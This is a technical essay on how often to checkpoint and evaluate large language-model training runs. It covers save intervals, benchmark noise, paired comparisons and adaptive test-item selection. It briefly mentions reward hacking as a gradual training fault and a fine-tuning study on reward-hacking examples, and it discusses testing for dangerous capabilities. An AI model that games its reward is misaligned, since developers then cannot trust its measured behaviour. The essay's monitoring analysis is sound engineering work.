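Inclusion AI used the formula to set the schedule for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters. Its paper, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), gives the interval in minutes as √(2880C/F), where C is the number of minutes a save takes and F is the number of failures a day. The team chose 48 minutes, which is the result if, for example, a save takes 48 seconds and the run fails once a day.

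Bigger clusters fail more often, so they need shorter intervals between checkpoints. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs and had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that each save took 2.5 seconds. At that speed the best interval is four minutes, and saving and redoing lost work take up 2.1 per cent of training time. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that DeepSeek's training platform typically saved every five minutes and wrote the data in the background within seconds.

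The best interval between saves also shortens when each save takes less time. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* that Meta reduced the time that saves block training by 77 per cent across its recommendation models. By the square-root rule, this cuts both the best interval and the total time lost by about half. Likewise, developers who reduce the compute for each evaluation by 77 per cent should evaluate about twice as often, and would still use about half as much compute on evaluation overall.

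### Why saving and evaluating need different intervals

The team should evaluate less often than it saves, because an evaluation takes much more GPU time than a save, and the silent faults it can detect are rarer than the crashes that saves protect against. Suppose the reference run's GPUs fail as often as those that trained Llama, once per 50,000 GPU-hours. The cluster then crashes every five hours. If a save holds up training for 18 seconds, as in Lablup's first phase, the team should save every 13 minutes. An evaluation takes 40 times as much GPU time as a save, and the faults it detects are 216 times rarer than crashes, so the team should wait √(40 × 216), or 93, times as long between evaluations as between saves.

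Using the same interval for saving and testing would be wasteful. Testing at every 13-minute save would cost about 39 million dollars, nearly as much as the training itself. If the run saved only every 21 hours, fewer than 2 per cent of attempts would reach the next save, because crashes occur every five hours on average. By Epoch AI's exact formula, each 21 hours of progress would then take about two weeks.

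The same logic applies to different kinds of failure in other large computations. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe systems that protect against minor memory errors with frequent, low-overhead saves and against the loss of whole machines with rarer, higher-overhead ones. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) considers errors that surface only after a delay or through a separate check. Their slides on the same work cover both several saves per check and several checks per save. Large training runs need the first pattern, because checking a model takes more compute than saving it. The K2 Team followed this pattern, saving about 20 times for every checkpoint it kept for evaluation.

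Hugging Face is an exception: it saved a checkpoint of SmolLM3 every two hours and tested each one. On the reference run, a two-hour interval would be best only if each evaluation pass cost about $37. So frequent testing can make sense for a small, cheap set of benchmarks even when a full evaluation would cost too much to run that often.

### When the risk changes during the run

The fault rate need not be constant. In 1974, Joseph Keller simplified the general problem in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* by treating inspections as a continuous density, n(t) per unit of time, instead of a list of dates. The gap between tests around time t is then 1/n(t), and the expected cost over the run is the integral of

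c·n(t) + λ(t)L(t)/(2n(t)).

The best density at each moment is

n(t) = √(λ(t)L(t)/(2c)).

When λ and L are constant, this reduces to the earlier square-root rule. To turn the density into a schedule, the planner places the kth test where the integral of n(t) from the start reaches k.

The approximation adds very little to the expected cost. Kaio and Osaki compared an inspection-density schedule with the exact optimum for equipment that becomes more likely to fail with age. The exact schedule placed the first inspection at time 123 and the next two after gaps of 77 and 70. The density method placed the first at 114, and its expected cost was 0.5 per cent higher.

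Suppose we still expect two faults in the reference run, but one of them in the first 15 days, when the code and data are new. The best schedule is to test every 12 hours for those 15 days and every 27 hours after that. It costs $777,000 in tests and late detection, compared with $831,000 for even spacing. Although the risk is five times as high early on, adjusting the schedule for it saves less than 7 per cent, so a team with only a vague idea of when faults occur can space its tests evenly.

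A known change, such as a switch to new data or software, concentrates the risk at one moment. A fault introduced by the change will run for about 10 hours on average before the next scheduled test and cost $208,000. An extra test soon after the change saves more than it costs on average if the chance of a new fault is above about 2% and the fault shows by then.

### Should tests become more frequent late in training?

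Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, argues for concentrating tests late in a run. He writes that some abilities appear late and suddenly, and that the loss may give no warning of them. He proposes testing more often before a model reaches the level of the best previous one, for example by shortening the intervals between tests exponentially after 10²² arithmetic operations. He also proposes stopping the run automatically if abilities jump.

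Keller's formula supports testing more often late in the run only if λ(t)L(t), the rate of problems times the daily cost of missing one, rises over time. For ordinary faults it usually doesn't, because a wasted day costs $480,000 whether it is day 10 or day 80, and software bugs have no obvious reason to cluster near the end. Sudden jumps in ability are a reason to test throughout the run, but they justify extra tests near the end only if they are more likely then.

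Dangerous abilities are a better case. Here λ(t) is the rate at which the model might cross a danger threshold, and L(t) is the expected harm for each day the crossing goes unnoticed. As long as the new model is weaker than an earlier one that its developer tested thoroughly and found safe, λ(t) should be low. It rises once the new model surpasses the earlier one, and L(t) may rise too if a stronger model can do more damage. This supports Hillebrandt's comparison with the best previous model. His fixed threshold is out of date, because 10,000 H100 processors perform 10²² operations in about 34 minutes at the speed Epoch AI assumes.

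Testing frequency should also rise more slowly than the risk, λ(t)L(t), because it scales with the square root of the risk. Testing twice as often is justified only if λ(t)L(t) quadruples. An exponential schedule might halve the interval every 10 days for the last 30 days, which makes sense only if the risk grows 64-fold in that month.

Another effect favors less frequent tests late in the run. Performance often improves by similar amounts each time training compute doubles, and at a constant speed each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The reference run doubles its compute between days 1 and 2, but its last doubling takes from day 45 to day 90. If each doubling is equally likely to bring a dangerous ability, λ(t) falls as 1/t. Tests should become more frequent late in the run only if the chance of a dangerous ability per doubling grows faster than the time a doubling takes.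 This is plausible when a run passes the previous frontier, but the developer has to argue for it in each case.

### Spacing by time, by tokens or by compute

Spacing tests by time or by tokens gives the same schedule as long as a run processes tokens at a steady speed. Lablup's run shows how the two can differ. When the team moved to longer sequences, each training step took more time, and the interval between saves grew from 133.5 to 199 minutes, although the best interval had grown by only 15 minutes. This made the schedule worse for protecting against crashes, which depend on hours of operation.

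Faults from bad data depend on the number of tokens processed, so if the run slows to half its speed, they arrive half as often per day. Each day a fault goes undetected still wastes as much machine time as before. The best interval therefore grows by a factor of √2 in days and shrinks by the same factor in tokens, which puts it halfway between a schedule fixed in days and one fixed in tokens. Either schedule is close enough unless the speed changes a great deal.

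A team might instead test each time total compute has grown by a fixed percentage. Some safety policies have set intervals in multiples of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. The table compares three ways to place 104 tests in the reference run, the third of which starts on day 1.

| Spacing | Gap between tests | Last gap | Best if λL |
|---|---|---|---|
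| Equal time | constant | 0.87 days | is constant |
| Test k at a time proportional to k² | grows as √t | 1.7 days | falls as 1/t |
| Equal multiples of compute (4.5 per cent steps) | grows as t | 3.9 days | falls as 1/t² |

Tests spaced at equal multiples are therefore too sparse late in the run, even if a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear in each doubling and the harm per day stays constant. The middle schedule is best in that case. Larger steps make the problem much worse. With one test per doubling, the last gap is 45 days, and a fault that starts during that gap would waste 10.8 million dollars on average before anyone found it.

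Geometric spacing works well for studying how a model learns, because changes are often fastest at the start. EleutherAI, for example, saved logarithmically spaced checkpoints while fine-tuning a model on examples of reward hacking. To detect faults, a team should schedule its regular tests by time or tokens. It can add tests at multiples of compute to look for new abilities.

### Delay in running the test and deciding

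A result is useful only once someone acts on it. If running the test and reaching a decision takes d days, a fault wastes h/2 + d days of training on average, and the daily cost becomes

c/h + λL(h/2 + d).

The extra term, λLd, does not contain h, so the best interval stays the same and testing more often can't reduce this cost. Half a day of delay costs the reference run about 480,000 dollars, or 1.1 per cent of its training cost, which is more than the cost of all 104 evaluations. Each hour removed from the delay saves 40,000 dollars over the run, the price of ten passes, so a team that already tests daily may gain more from faster tests or an engineer on call than from more frequent tests.

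Only the average delay matters, because the loss grows in proportion to the delay. But if frequent tests create a queue of results that people are slow to read, the delay d grows as the interval h shrinks, and the best interval is longer than the rule gives.

For hardware errors that take longer to detect than the usual interval between saves, Saxena and colleagues instead recommend an interval slightly longer than the detection time. This seems to be an artefact of their formula, which rounds the detection time down to a whole number of save intervals, so a detection time slightly shorter than the interval counts as zero. Without the rounding, the average loss is half an interval plus the full detection time, and the best interval is the same as before. Their advice to keep more than one checkpoint still holds, because any checkpoint saved between the error and its detection may be corrupted.

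### Finding when a fault began

The square-root rule assumes that the team can resume from just before the fault. If the team trusts only the last checkpoint that passed an evaluation, it loses the whole interval instead of half. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give the best interval for this case as √(c/(λL)), without the factor of 2, which is 0.61 days for the reference run. The expected cost rises from $831,000 to $1.18 million.

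Stored checkpoints can recover most of the difference. Suppose the team saves a checkpoint every two hours and a test fails 21 hours after the last clean test, leaving about ten untested checkpoints in between. The team can find the last clean one by bisection, which means testing the middle checkpoint and then repeating the search in the half where the fault began. This takes at most four tests, which cost 16,000 dollars. On average, the checkpoint it finds is an hour older than the fault, while the one that passed the last test before the failure is more than 10 hours older. At 20,000 dollars an hour, restarting from the later checkpoint saves about 172,000 dollars per fault after paying for the tests.

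That assumes the cluster does not sit idle during the tests. If each test takes four hours, running four in a row would idle the cluster for 16 hours and cost 320,000 dollars, more than the search could save. In that case, the team should test all ten checkpoints at once on the idle GPUs, which takes four hours. Often the wait adds no cost, because training cannot resume until engineers have found and repaired the cause. Knowing when the fault began also helps them find the cause, since they can look for changes to the code or data at that point.

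Bisection works only if the team has kept the checkpoints. With a half-day delay, the reference run would need to keep about 33 hours of saves, or 16 checkpoints, and could delete the intermediate ones after each clean result. A checkpoint in Lablup's run was about 1.3 terabytes, so 16 of that size would fill 1 per cent of the cluster's storage. Keeping every checkpoint takes much more space. Storage use on that cluster grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints.

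The method also requires a fault that persists once it starts and a test that gives the right answer every time, since one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. It finds the first checkpoint at which the fault is visible, which may be later than the actual start. The K2 Team, for example, once had to go back to well before the visible jump in its loss. For a problem that develops gradually, such as reward hacking, it is safer to resume from a checkpoint somewhat earlier than the last one that looks clean.

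## How many test items per evaluation: noise and its sources

The square-root rule assumed a perfect test. Real scores are noisy, so a healthy model can score badly by chance and a faulty one can score well. Using more items reduces only part of this noise.

### The variance of a score

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked, so the score depends on which items they happened to include. A model that samples its answers may get the same item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Training changes the parameters at every step, so the model's ability fluctuates from one checkpoint to another. Repeating a run with a different random seed, which sets the starting parameters or the order of the data, also produces a slightly different model.

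If these effects are independent, a checkpoint tested on n items with K answers to each has a score S with variance (the square of the standard deviation)

Var(S) = σ²_item/n + σ²_answer/(nK) + σ²_checkpoint + σ²_seed.

Adding test items reduces only the first two terms. A developer can reduce σ²_checkpoint only by testing more checkpoints, and σ²_seed only by training more models.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the first two terms. When answers are either right or wrong and the model answers each item once, these terms add up to p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 60 per cent and its ability fluctuates between checkpoints with an assumed standard deviation of 0.8 points. A single run has only one seed, so the last term drops out.

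| Items | Noise from items and answers (points) | Checkpoint fluctuation | Combined standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With 500 items, about one score in twenty is off by more than 4.6 points. Increasing the test from 500 to 2,000 items lowers the standard deviation by one point, but increasing it from 2,000 to 10,000 lowers it by only another 0.4. If the reference run's 4,000-dollar pass has 2,000 items and cost is proportional to the number of items, a daily pass with 10,000 items would cost 1.8 million dollars over the run instead of 360,000.

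The formula also assumes that items are independent, but many are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. Miller measured a standard error (the standard deviation of an average score) on DROP about three times as large as the formula gives, so DROP is about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent items.

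### Random answers and disagreeing judges

The more items a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, the larger the share of the noise that comes from its answers. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, which makes σ²_item 1/12 and σ²_answer 1/6, so two thirds of the variance comes from the answers. Drawing two answers per item cuts the total variance by a third, and drawing four cuts it by half. If the total number of answers is fixed, though, new items reduce the variance more than repeats do. Asking 1,000 items twice gives a variance a third higher than asking 2,000 items once.

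Miller's example implies a standard deviation of 7.5 points for 30 items, 4.1 for 100 and 1.8 for 500. Several teams have measured similar values by testing the same model repeatedly on the same items. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small mathematics benchmarks such as AIME'24, which has 30 problems. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic model, reports an average of 3.1 points on a 100-question benchmark, although almost 90 per cent of its results varied by less than one point. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports more than 1.5 points, based on 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks.

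That last figure holds even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test, lowering it to 0 means the model always gets right the items it used to get right 60 per cent of the time, and always gets wrong those it used to get right 40 per cent of the time. This removes the randomness in the answers but increases the differences between items, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce the noise.

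Another model usually grades open-ended answers, which adds noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measures this grading noise separately for agents that use tools. Repeating the whole task gave standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points for two models, while regrading fixed transcripts gave 0.95 and 0.8.

Adding items does not reduce all of a judge's error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgments and found that when a judge systematically favours some models over others, only adding judges reduces the error. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, a single judge giving marks from 0 to 5 could not reach the conventional standard of reliability even with unlimited items. One judge was enough when it compared two models' answers directly, though the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation,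 Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that differences between judges made up 44 per cent of the variance on a safety benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with an answer key, about 80 per cent of the variance came from the items.

The simplest protection against judge bias is to keep the same judge and prompt for the whole run. If the judge scores two checkpoints too low by the same amount, the difference between them is unchanged. This fails if the model gradually learns to write in a style that the judge scores highly, so a second judge is most useful when the training reward also comes from a model.

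### Reusing the same items

Monitoring mostly tracks changes in a model's performance, and a developer can measure these much more precisely than absolute performance by testing successive checkpoints on the same items. An unusually hard set of items lowers the scores of both checkpoints being compared, so most of that error cancels in the difference between them.

Let dᵢ be the later checkpoint's score on item i minus the earlier one's, and d̄ the average of these differences. Miller's paired standard error is

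SE = √[Σᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))].

When two checkpoints are scored on the same n items, the variance of the difference between their mean scores is [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)]/n, where A and B are the two checkpoints' scores on an item. The more closely the checkpoints agree on which items are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller the variance of the difference. For items marked right or wrong, this variance is approximately (u + w − (u − w)²)/n, where u is the share of items that changed from wrong to right and w is the share that changed from right to wrong.

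Suppose two checkpoints both score 60 per cent on the same 2,000 items, but 5 per cent of the items went from right to wrong between them and another 5 per cent went from wrong to right. The standard error of the difference in scores is 0.71 points. With a fresh set of 2,000 items for each checkpoint, it would be 1.55 points, and reducing it to 0.71 would take 9,600 items per checkpoint.

The 10 per cent share of changed items is an assumption, and the true share will be higher if the model samples its answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p)/n when each model answers once. In this example, that gives a standard error of 1.1 points, still well below 1.55. Checkpoints from one run should agree more than separately trained models do, but a developer can easily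 use stored answers to measure the share of items that change.

Pairing does not remove the checkpoint fluctuation, which enters the difference twice:

Var(difference) = (paired variance per item)/n + 2σ²_checkpoint.

With a fluctuation of 0.8 points, the standard deviation is 1.33 points with the same 2,000 items and 1.92 with fresh ones. An unlimited number of items would only reduce it to 1.13, so a team that already reuses its items gains little by adding more.

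Wang also warns that a training curve measured on one set of items hides the noise from choosing those items. The curve may be smooth but still be several points away from the model's accuracy on all questions of that kind. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that common reporting methods can confuse different notions of performance. Someone looking for a sudden fault can mostly ignore this distinction, but the item noise applies in full when a decision depends on the level itself, such as whether a dangerous ability has passed a fixed threshold.

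### Comparing one run with another

Seeds affect comparisons with an earlier run, such as the comparison that exposed SmolLM3's bug, but not comparisons within a run. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for their starting parameters. The table compares how much scores varied between the ten models with the standard error from item sampling (converted from the paper's 95 per cent intervals).

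| Benchmark | Items | Standard error from items (points) | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

On MMLU, the random seed contributed more noise than the test items. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds often differed by 0.8 points, so a new run scoring a point below its predecessor is little evidence of a fault. The models averaged 26 per cent, barely above chance, when they had to choose a letter. When Madaan and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, the average rose to 37 per cent and the variation between seeds fell to 0.2 points.

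Fine-tuning can be much less repeatable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed between fine-tuning runs moved scores about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from sampling 1,000 items. A developer comparing fine-tuning runs should therefore repeat at least one of them before blaming a bug for a difference of a few points.

### Signal and noise in thirty benchmarks

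A benchmark with little noise is useful only if it also gives different scores to models that differ in ability. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) notes that the variance of a right-or-wrong score is highest at 50 per cent accuracy, so a four-choice test can look stable just because the model is guessing and getting about 25 per cent right.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured both properties on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. They used 465 models, ranging in size from tiny experimental models to models with 32 billion parameters. These included 225 small models trained on 25 different collections of text, 73 models from other developers, and the last 30 checkpoints of each of four OLMo 2 runs. Another 20 models, each with a billion parameters, differed only in their seed or the order of their data.

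They define noise as the standard deviation of the scores of a run's last few checkpoints, divided by their average. Signal is the largest gap between any two models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score of those models. The signal-to-noise ratio is

(max |mⱼ − mₖ| / m̄) / (standard deviation of the last checkpoints / their mean),

where mⱼ and mₖ are the final scores of two models and m̄ is the average over all of them.

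On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of billion-parameter models ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. In the OLMo 2 runs with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, the noise on the same benchmark was 1.4 per cent of the score. At 60 per cent accuracy that would be 0.84 points, close to the 0.8 assumed earlier. The noise was about 0.3 per cent of the score on HellaSwag, a much larger test, and 3.7 per cent on HumanEval in the largest run. Part of this noise comes from individual answers flipping between checkpoints. More items would average that part out, so the noise that would remain with any number of items is smaller than these figures.

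Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. A developer can therefore use one run's checkpoints to tell roughly which benchmarks are unreliable. Twenty checkpoints were usually enough to estimate the noise to within 20 per cent, but five were not.

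Heineman and colleagues then tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts good decisions. Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that did best. "Decision accuracy" is the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order. Signal alone and noise alone predicted decision accuracy poorly, but their ratio explained much of its variation between benchmarks (R² = 0.626). The number of items in a benchmark mattered less than the ratio. Most of the gain from adding items came in the first thousand, and 1,000 questions from ARC Easy gave better decisions than all of MMLU.

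Three changes improved the results:

| Change | Effect on decision accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average the scores of the final checkpoints | 68.9 to 71.3 per cent for the 30-benchmark average |
| Keep only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios | Up 2.6 percentage points |
| Replace accuracy with bits per byte | 77.0 to 83.7 per cent for the 30-benchmark average |

Dropping subjects probably helps partly because some contain bad questions. Earlier researchers found errors in at least 5 per cent of the questions in each of 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

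Bits per byte measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. It registers small improvements even when the model still gets the item wrong. For billion-parameter models, using it instead of accuracy raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming benchmark MBPP. These models could solve few such problems, so accuracy provided little signal, and the gain should be smaller for a strong model. Bits per byte can also miss faults in how a model writes its own answers, since it measures only the probability of a given answer.

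The study is about choosing data, however. For a fault monitor, the numerator should be how far a score falls when something breaks, which may be only weakly related to how widely healthy models' scores differ. A team that plants faults in small runs to measure a test's power can also record this fall and divide it by the same checkpoint noise.

### Averaging over checkpoints

The temporary drop in the scores of the K2 Team's 3.7-billion-parameter model was an extreme case of fluctuation between checkpoints. Testing on more items would only have confirmed that the scores were low.

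Spreading the items over several checkpoints can reduce this noise with little extra compute. Giving each of five checkpoints a different 400 items takes as many answers as giving one checkpoint all 2,000. If the fluctuations are independent, the standard deviation of the average falls from 1.36 points to 1.15. In one example, Wang compared two training methods, both started from the same checkpoint, on SWE-Bench Verified. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with single checkpoints and 3.5 when Wang averaged the answers over five consecutive ones. By convention, a difference above about 2 standard errors counts as significant.

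Developers can also average the parameters of several checkpoints and test the merged model once. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this only for evaluation, while training continues from the latest unmerged checkpoint. In theory, merging N checkpoints divides the variance of the parameter noise by N if their fluctuations are independent. The paper measured how consistently later checkpoints outscored earlier ones, on a scale where 1 means always and 0 means no relationship. Merging four checkpoints raised this measure from 0.24 to 0.75 on the reading test RACE but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20 on MMLU.

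Merging also changes the level of the score. During NVIDIA's 25-trillion-token run for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), merged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than unmerged ones while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was stable. The gap mostly closed as the learning rate fell over the last 5 trillion tokens. A team should therefore compare merged checkpoints only with other merged ones. The result also suggests that checkpoints are more erratic in the middle of a run, so noise measured at the end, as in *Signal and Noise*, may underestimate the noise a team will see while monitoring.

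Averaging across checkpoints dilutes the effect of a recent fault. If the reference run saves every two hours, an average of five saves reaches back eight hours, and a fault that began three hours ago affects only two of them. An average detection delay of four hours would cost 160,000 dollars over the run. It makes sense to average when looking for small, lasting changes, and to check the newest checkpoint separately for large ones.

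### Many small evaluations or a few large ones

Suppose the reference run has enough compute to test 2,000 items a day. It could test 500 items every six hours, 2,000 once a day, or 10,000 every five days. It always reuses the same items, the results on 10 per cent of them differ between any two checkpoints, and the fluctuation is again 0.8 points. Each score then varies around the model's usual level with variance 0.05/n + 0.008², where n is the number of items per test.

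We assume that the team knows the usual level well and reacts to a sudden drop when the average of the scores since the drop is three standard deviations below that level. If that takes k scores at intervals of h, the average delay is h/2 + (k − 1)h.

| | 500 items every 6 hours | 2,000 items daily | 10,000 items every 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one score (points) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
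| Delay for a sudden drop of 5 points | 3 hours | 12 hours | 2.5 days |
| Delay for a sudden drop of 1.5 points | 39 hours | 3.5 days | 12.5 days |
| Smallest steady decline noticeable over 20 days (points) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

Small, frequent tests detect both drops sooner. A single score from 500 items is too noisy to reveal a drop of 1.5 points, but seven such scores arrive within two days and together can reveal it. Testing more often also creates more chances of a false alarm. Raising the alarm threshold from three to 3.4 standard deviations would reduce false alarms to roughly the rate of daily testing. Detecting the smaller drop would then take 51 hours, still less than the 3.5 days needed with daily testing.

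A slow drift has no clear starting point, so the team fits a straight line to its scores. Over T days with B items a day, the variance of the estimated slope is approximately

12(0.05/B + σ²_checkpoint·h)/T³.

Item noise depends only on the number of items per day, however the team divides them among tests. Checkpoint noise grows with the interval h between tests, because fewer tests sample fewer checkpoints. Frequent testing therefore helps measure drift too. Without checkpoint fluctuation, all three schedules would measure drift equally well.

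These results assume that fluctuations at successive tests are independent. If an unusually weak checkpoint is still weak six hours later, the extra tests add less information. Over several weeks the model also learns some items and forgets others. More than 10 per cent will have changed in this way, so a decline on 500 items may not reflect a decline in general ability. An occasional large evaluation can check whether it does.

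The earlier finding that half a test may be worth nothing applies to a decision based on one result. Small tests avoid this problem if the team combines their scores, but not if it looks at each score alone and ignores inconclusive ones.

Fixed costs limit how often it is practical to evaluate. If loading and preparation take 30 per cent of the reference run's 4,000-dollar pass, about the same share as in the HumanEval test described earlier, each evaluation has 1,200 dollars of overhead. Four evaluations a day would have 4,800 dollars of overhead, which is more than the daily budget. Two a day would leave enough for about 570 items each. That schedule would detect a 5-point drop in 6 hours instead of 12, but a 1.5-point drop in 78 hours instead of 84, so it is useful mainly for catching large, sudden faults.

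## Which test items to run: optimal design and adaptive testing

The calculations so far assumed that all items are equally useful, so running more of them was the only way to make a score more precise. But an item that every recent checkpoint has answered correctly uses as much compute as a harder one and reveals almost nothing new. In one large study of real training runs, 50 well-chosen items gave smoother progress curves than 500 random ones. A developer needs to know how earlier models answered the items to choose them this way, but a model with a fault may not behave like any earlier model.

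### Choosing observations to reduce a variance

The general theory of optimal design predates language models. Kiefer and Wolfowitz, in *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (1959), asked at which values of a variable an experimenter should take observations, and in what proportions. The experimenter decides which quantity to estimate, works out how the variance of the estimate depends on the design, and chooses the design that minimizes that variance.

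Suppose a developer fits a straight line to n scores from a run of length T to estimate how fast the model is improving. If each score has variance σ² and the tests are evenly spaced, the variance of the slope is about 12σ²/(nT²). Running half the tests at the start and half at the end cuts the variance to a third of that, 4σ²/(nT²). But with no tests in the middle, the developer can't detect a fault that occurs partway through until the run is over, and can't tell whether the curve bends.

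With several unknowns, such as a model's abilities in mathematics and in languages, the information from the observations adds up to a matrix M. Its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimates. "Small" can then mean different things:

| Criterion | What the design does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| D | Maximises det M, which shrinks the joint region of uncertainty | All the unknowns matter |
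| c | Minimises cᵀM⁻¹c, the variance of one combination of the unknowns | One quantity matters, such as a slope |
| V | Minimises Σₜ xₜᵀM⁻¹xₜ, the total variance of predictions at chosen points xₜ | The aim is to predict many results |

Kiefer's *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems, II* (1961) derives D-optimum designs for quadratic curves, among other problems. For a quadratic in one variable, the D-optimum design puts a third of the observations at each end of the range and a third in the middle.

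With only one unknown, all three criteria give the same rule, which is to collect as much information as possible. But the best test items for a model depend on its ability, which the test is meant to measure. This problem doesn't arise when fitting a straight line, because the best places to measure the line don't depend on its slope.

### How much one answer reveals

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each model an ability θ. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

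p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering the item correctly. The item's discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of θ. It is the square of the rate at which p changes with ability, divided by the variance of the answer:

I = (dp/dθ)²/(p(1 − p)) = a²p(1 − p),

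because dp/dθ = ap(1 − p).

Suppose two items both have a discrimination of 1, and the model answers one correctly 50 per cent of the time and the other 95 per cent of the time. If ability rises by 0.1, the chance of a correct answer rises by 2.5 percentage points on the harder item and by about 0.5 on the easier one. Answers to the harder item are noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.5 against 0.22, but the larger change outweighs the extra noise, so the harder item provides 5.3 times as much information (0.25 against 0.0475).

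The standard error of the estimated ability is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items that the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly give a standard error of 0.2. If the chance were 95 per cent, the same precision would take 526 items.

As a model improves, the most informative items change. The table gives the information from items with a discrimination of 1.

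| Item difficulty | Early checkpoint (θ = −2) | Middle checkpoint (θ = 0) | Late checkpoint (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.250 |

For the late checkpoint, one hard item gives as much information as 14 easy ones. Matching an item's difficulty to the model's ability matters more when the item's discrimination is high. An item with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1 when difficulty equals ability, but less (0.071 against 0.105) when they are 2 apart.

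### Fluid Benchmarking on six training runs

Computerised tests for people have long used this idea by giving harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to models during pre-training. They first estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of 102 earlier models on a public leaderboard, excluding the models under test and their close relatives.

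Every test starts with the same item. After each answer, the program re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item with the most Fisher information at that estimate. It stops after a fixed number of items, and the final ability estimate is the score.

The team applied the method to six runs with public checkpoints: Amber-6.7B, OLMo1-7B, OLMo2-7B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and K2-65B. They tested 61 to 94 checkpoints per run, 467 in all, on six benchmarks. To separate the effect of the ability scale from that of item selection, they compared the method with both plain accuracy and ability estimates on random items.

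The validity measure is the number of places by which a prediction of a model's rank on one benchmark, based on its score on another benchmark of the same skill, is off. The variance measure is the sum of the absolute changes between successive checkpoints, divided by the net change over the run. It is about 1 for a steadily rising curve and higher for a jagged one. Lower is better for both measures.

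| Measure and method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error: random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Rank error: random items, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Rank error: adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variation: random items, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Variation: random items, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
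| Variation: adaptive items, ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The ability scale accounted for most of the gain in validity, and adaptive item selection accounted for most of the reduction in variation. With 500 items, adaptive selection hardly improved the rank predictions but still halved the variation, which is more useful to someone watching a single run.

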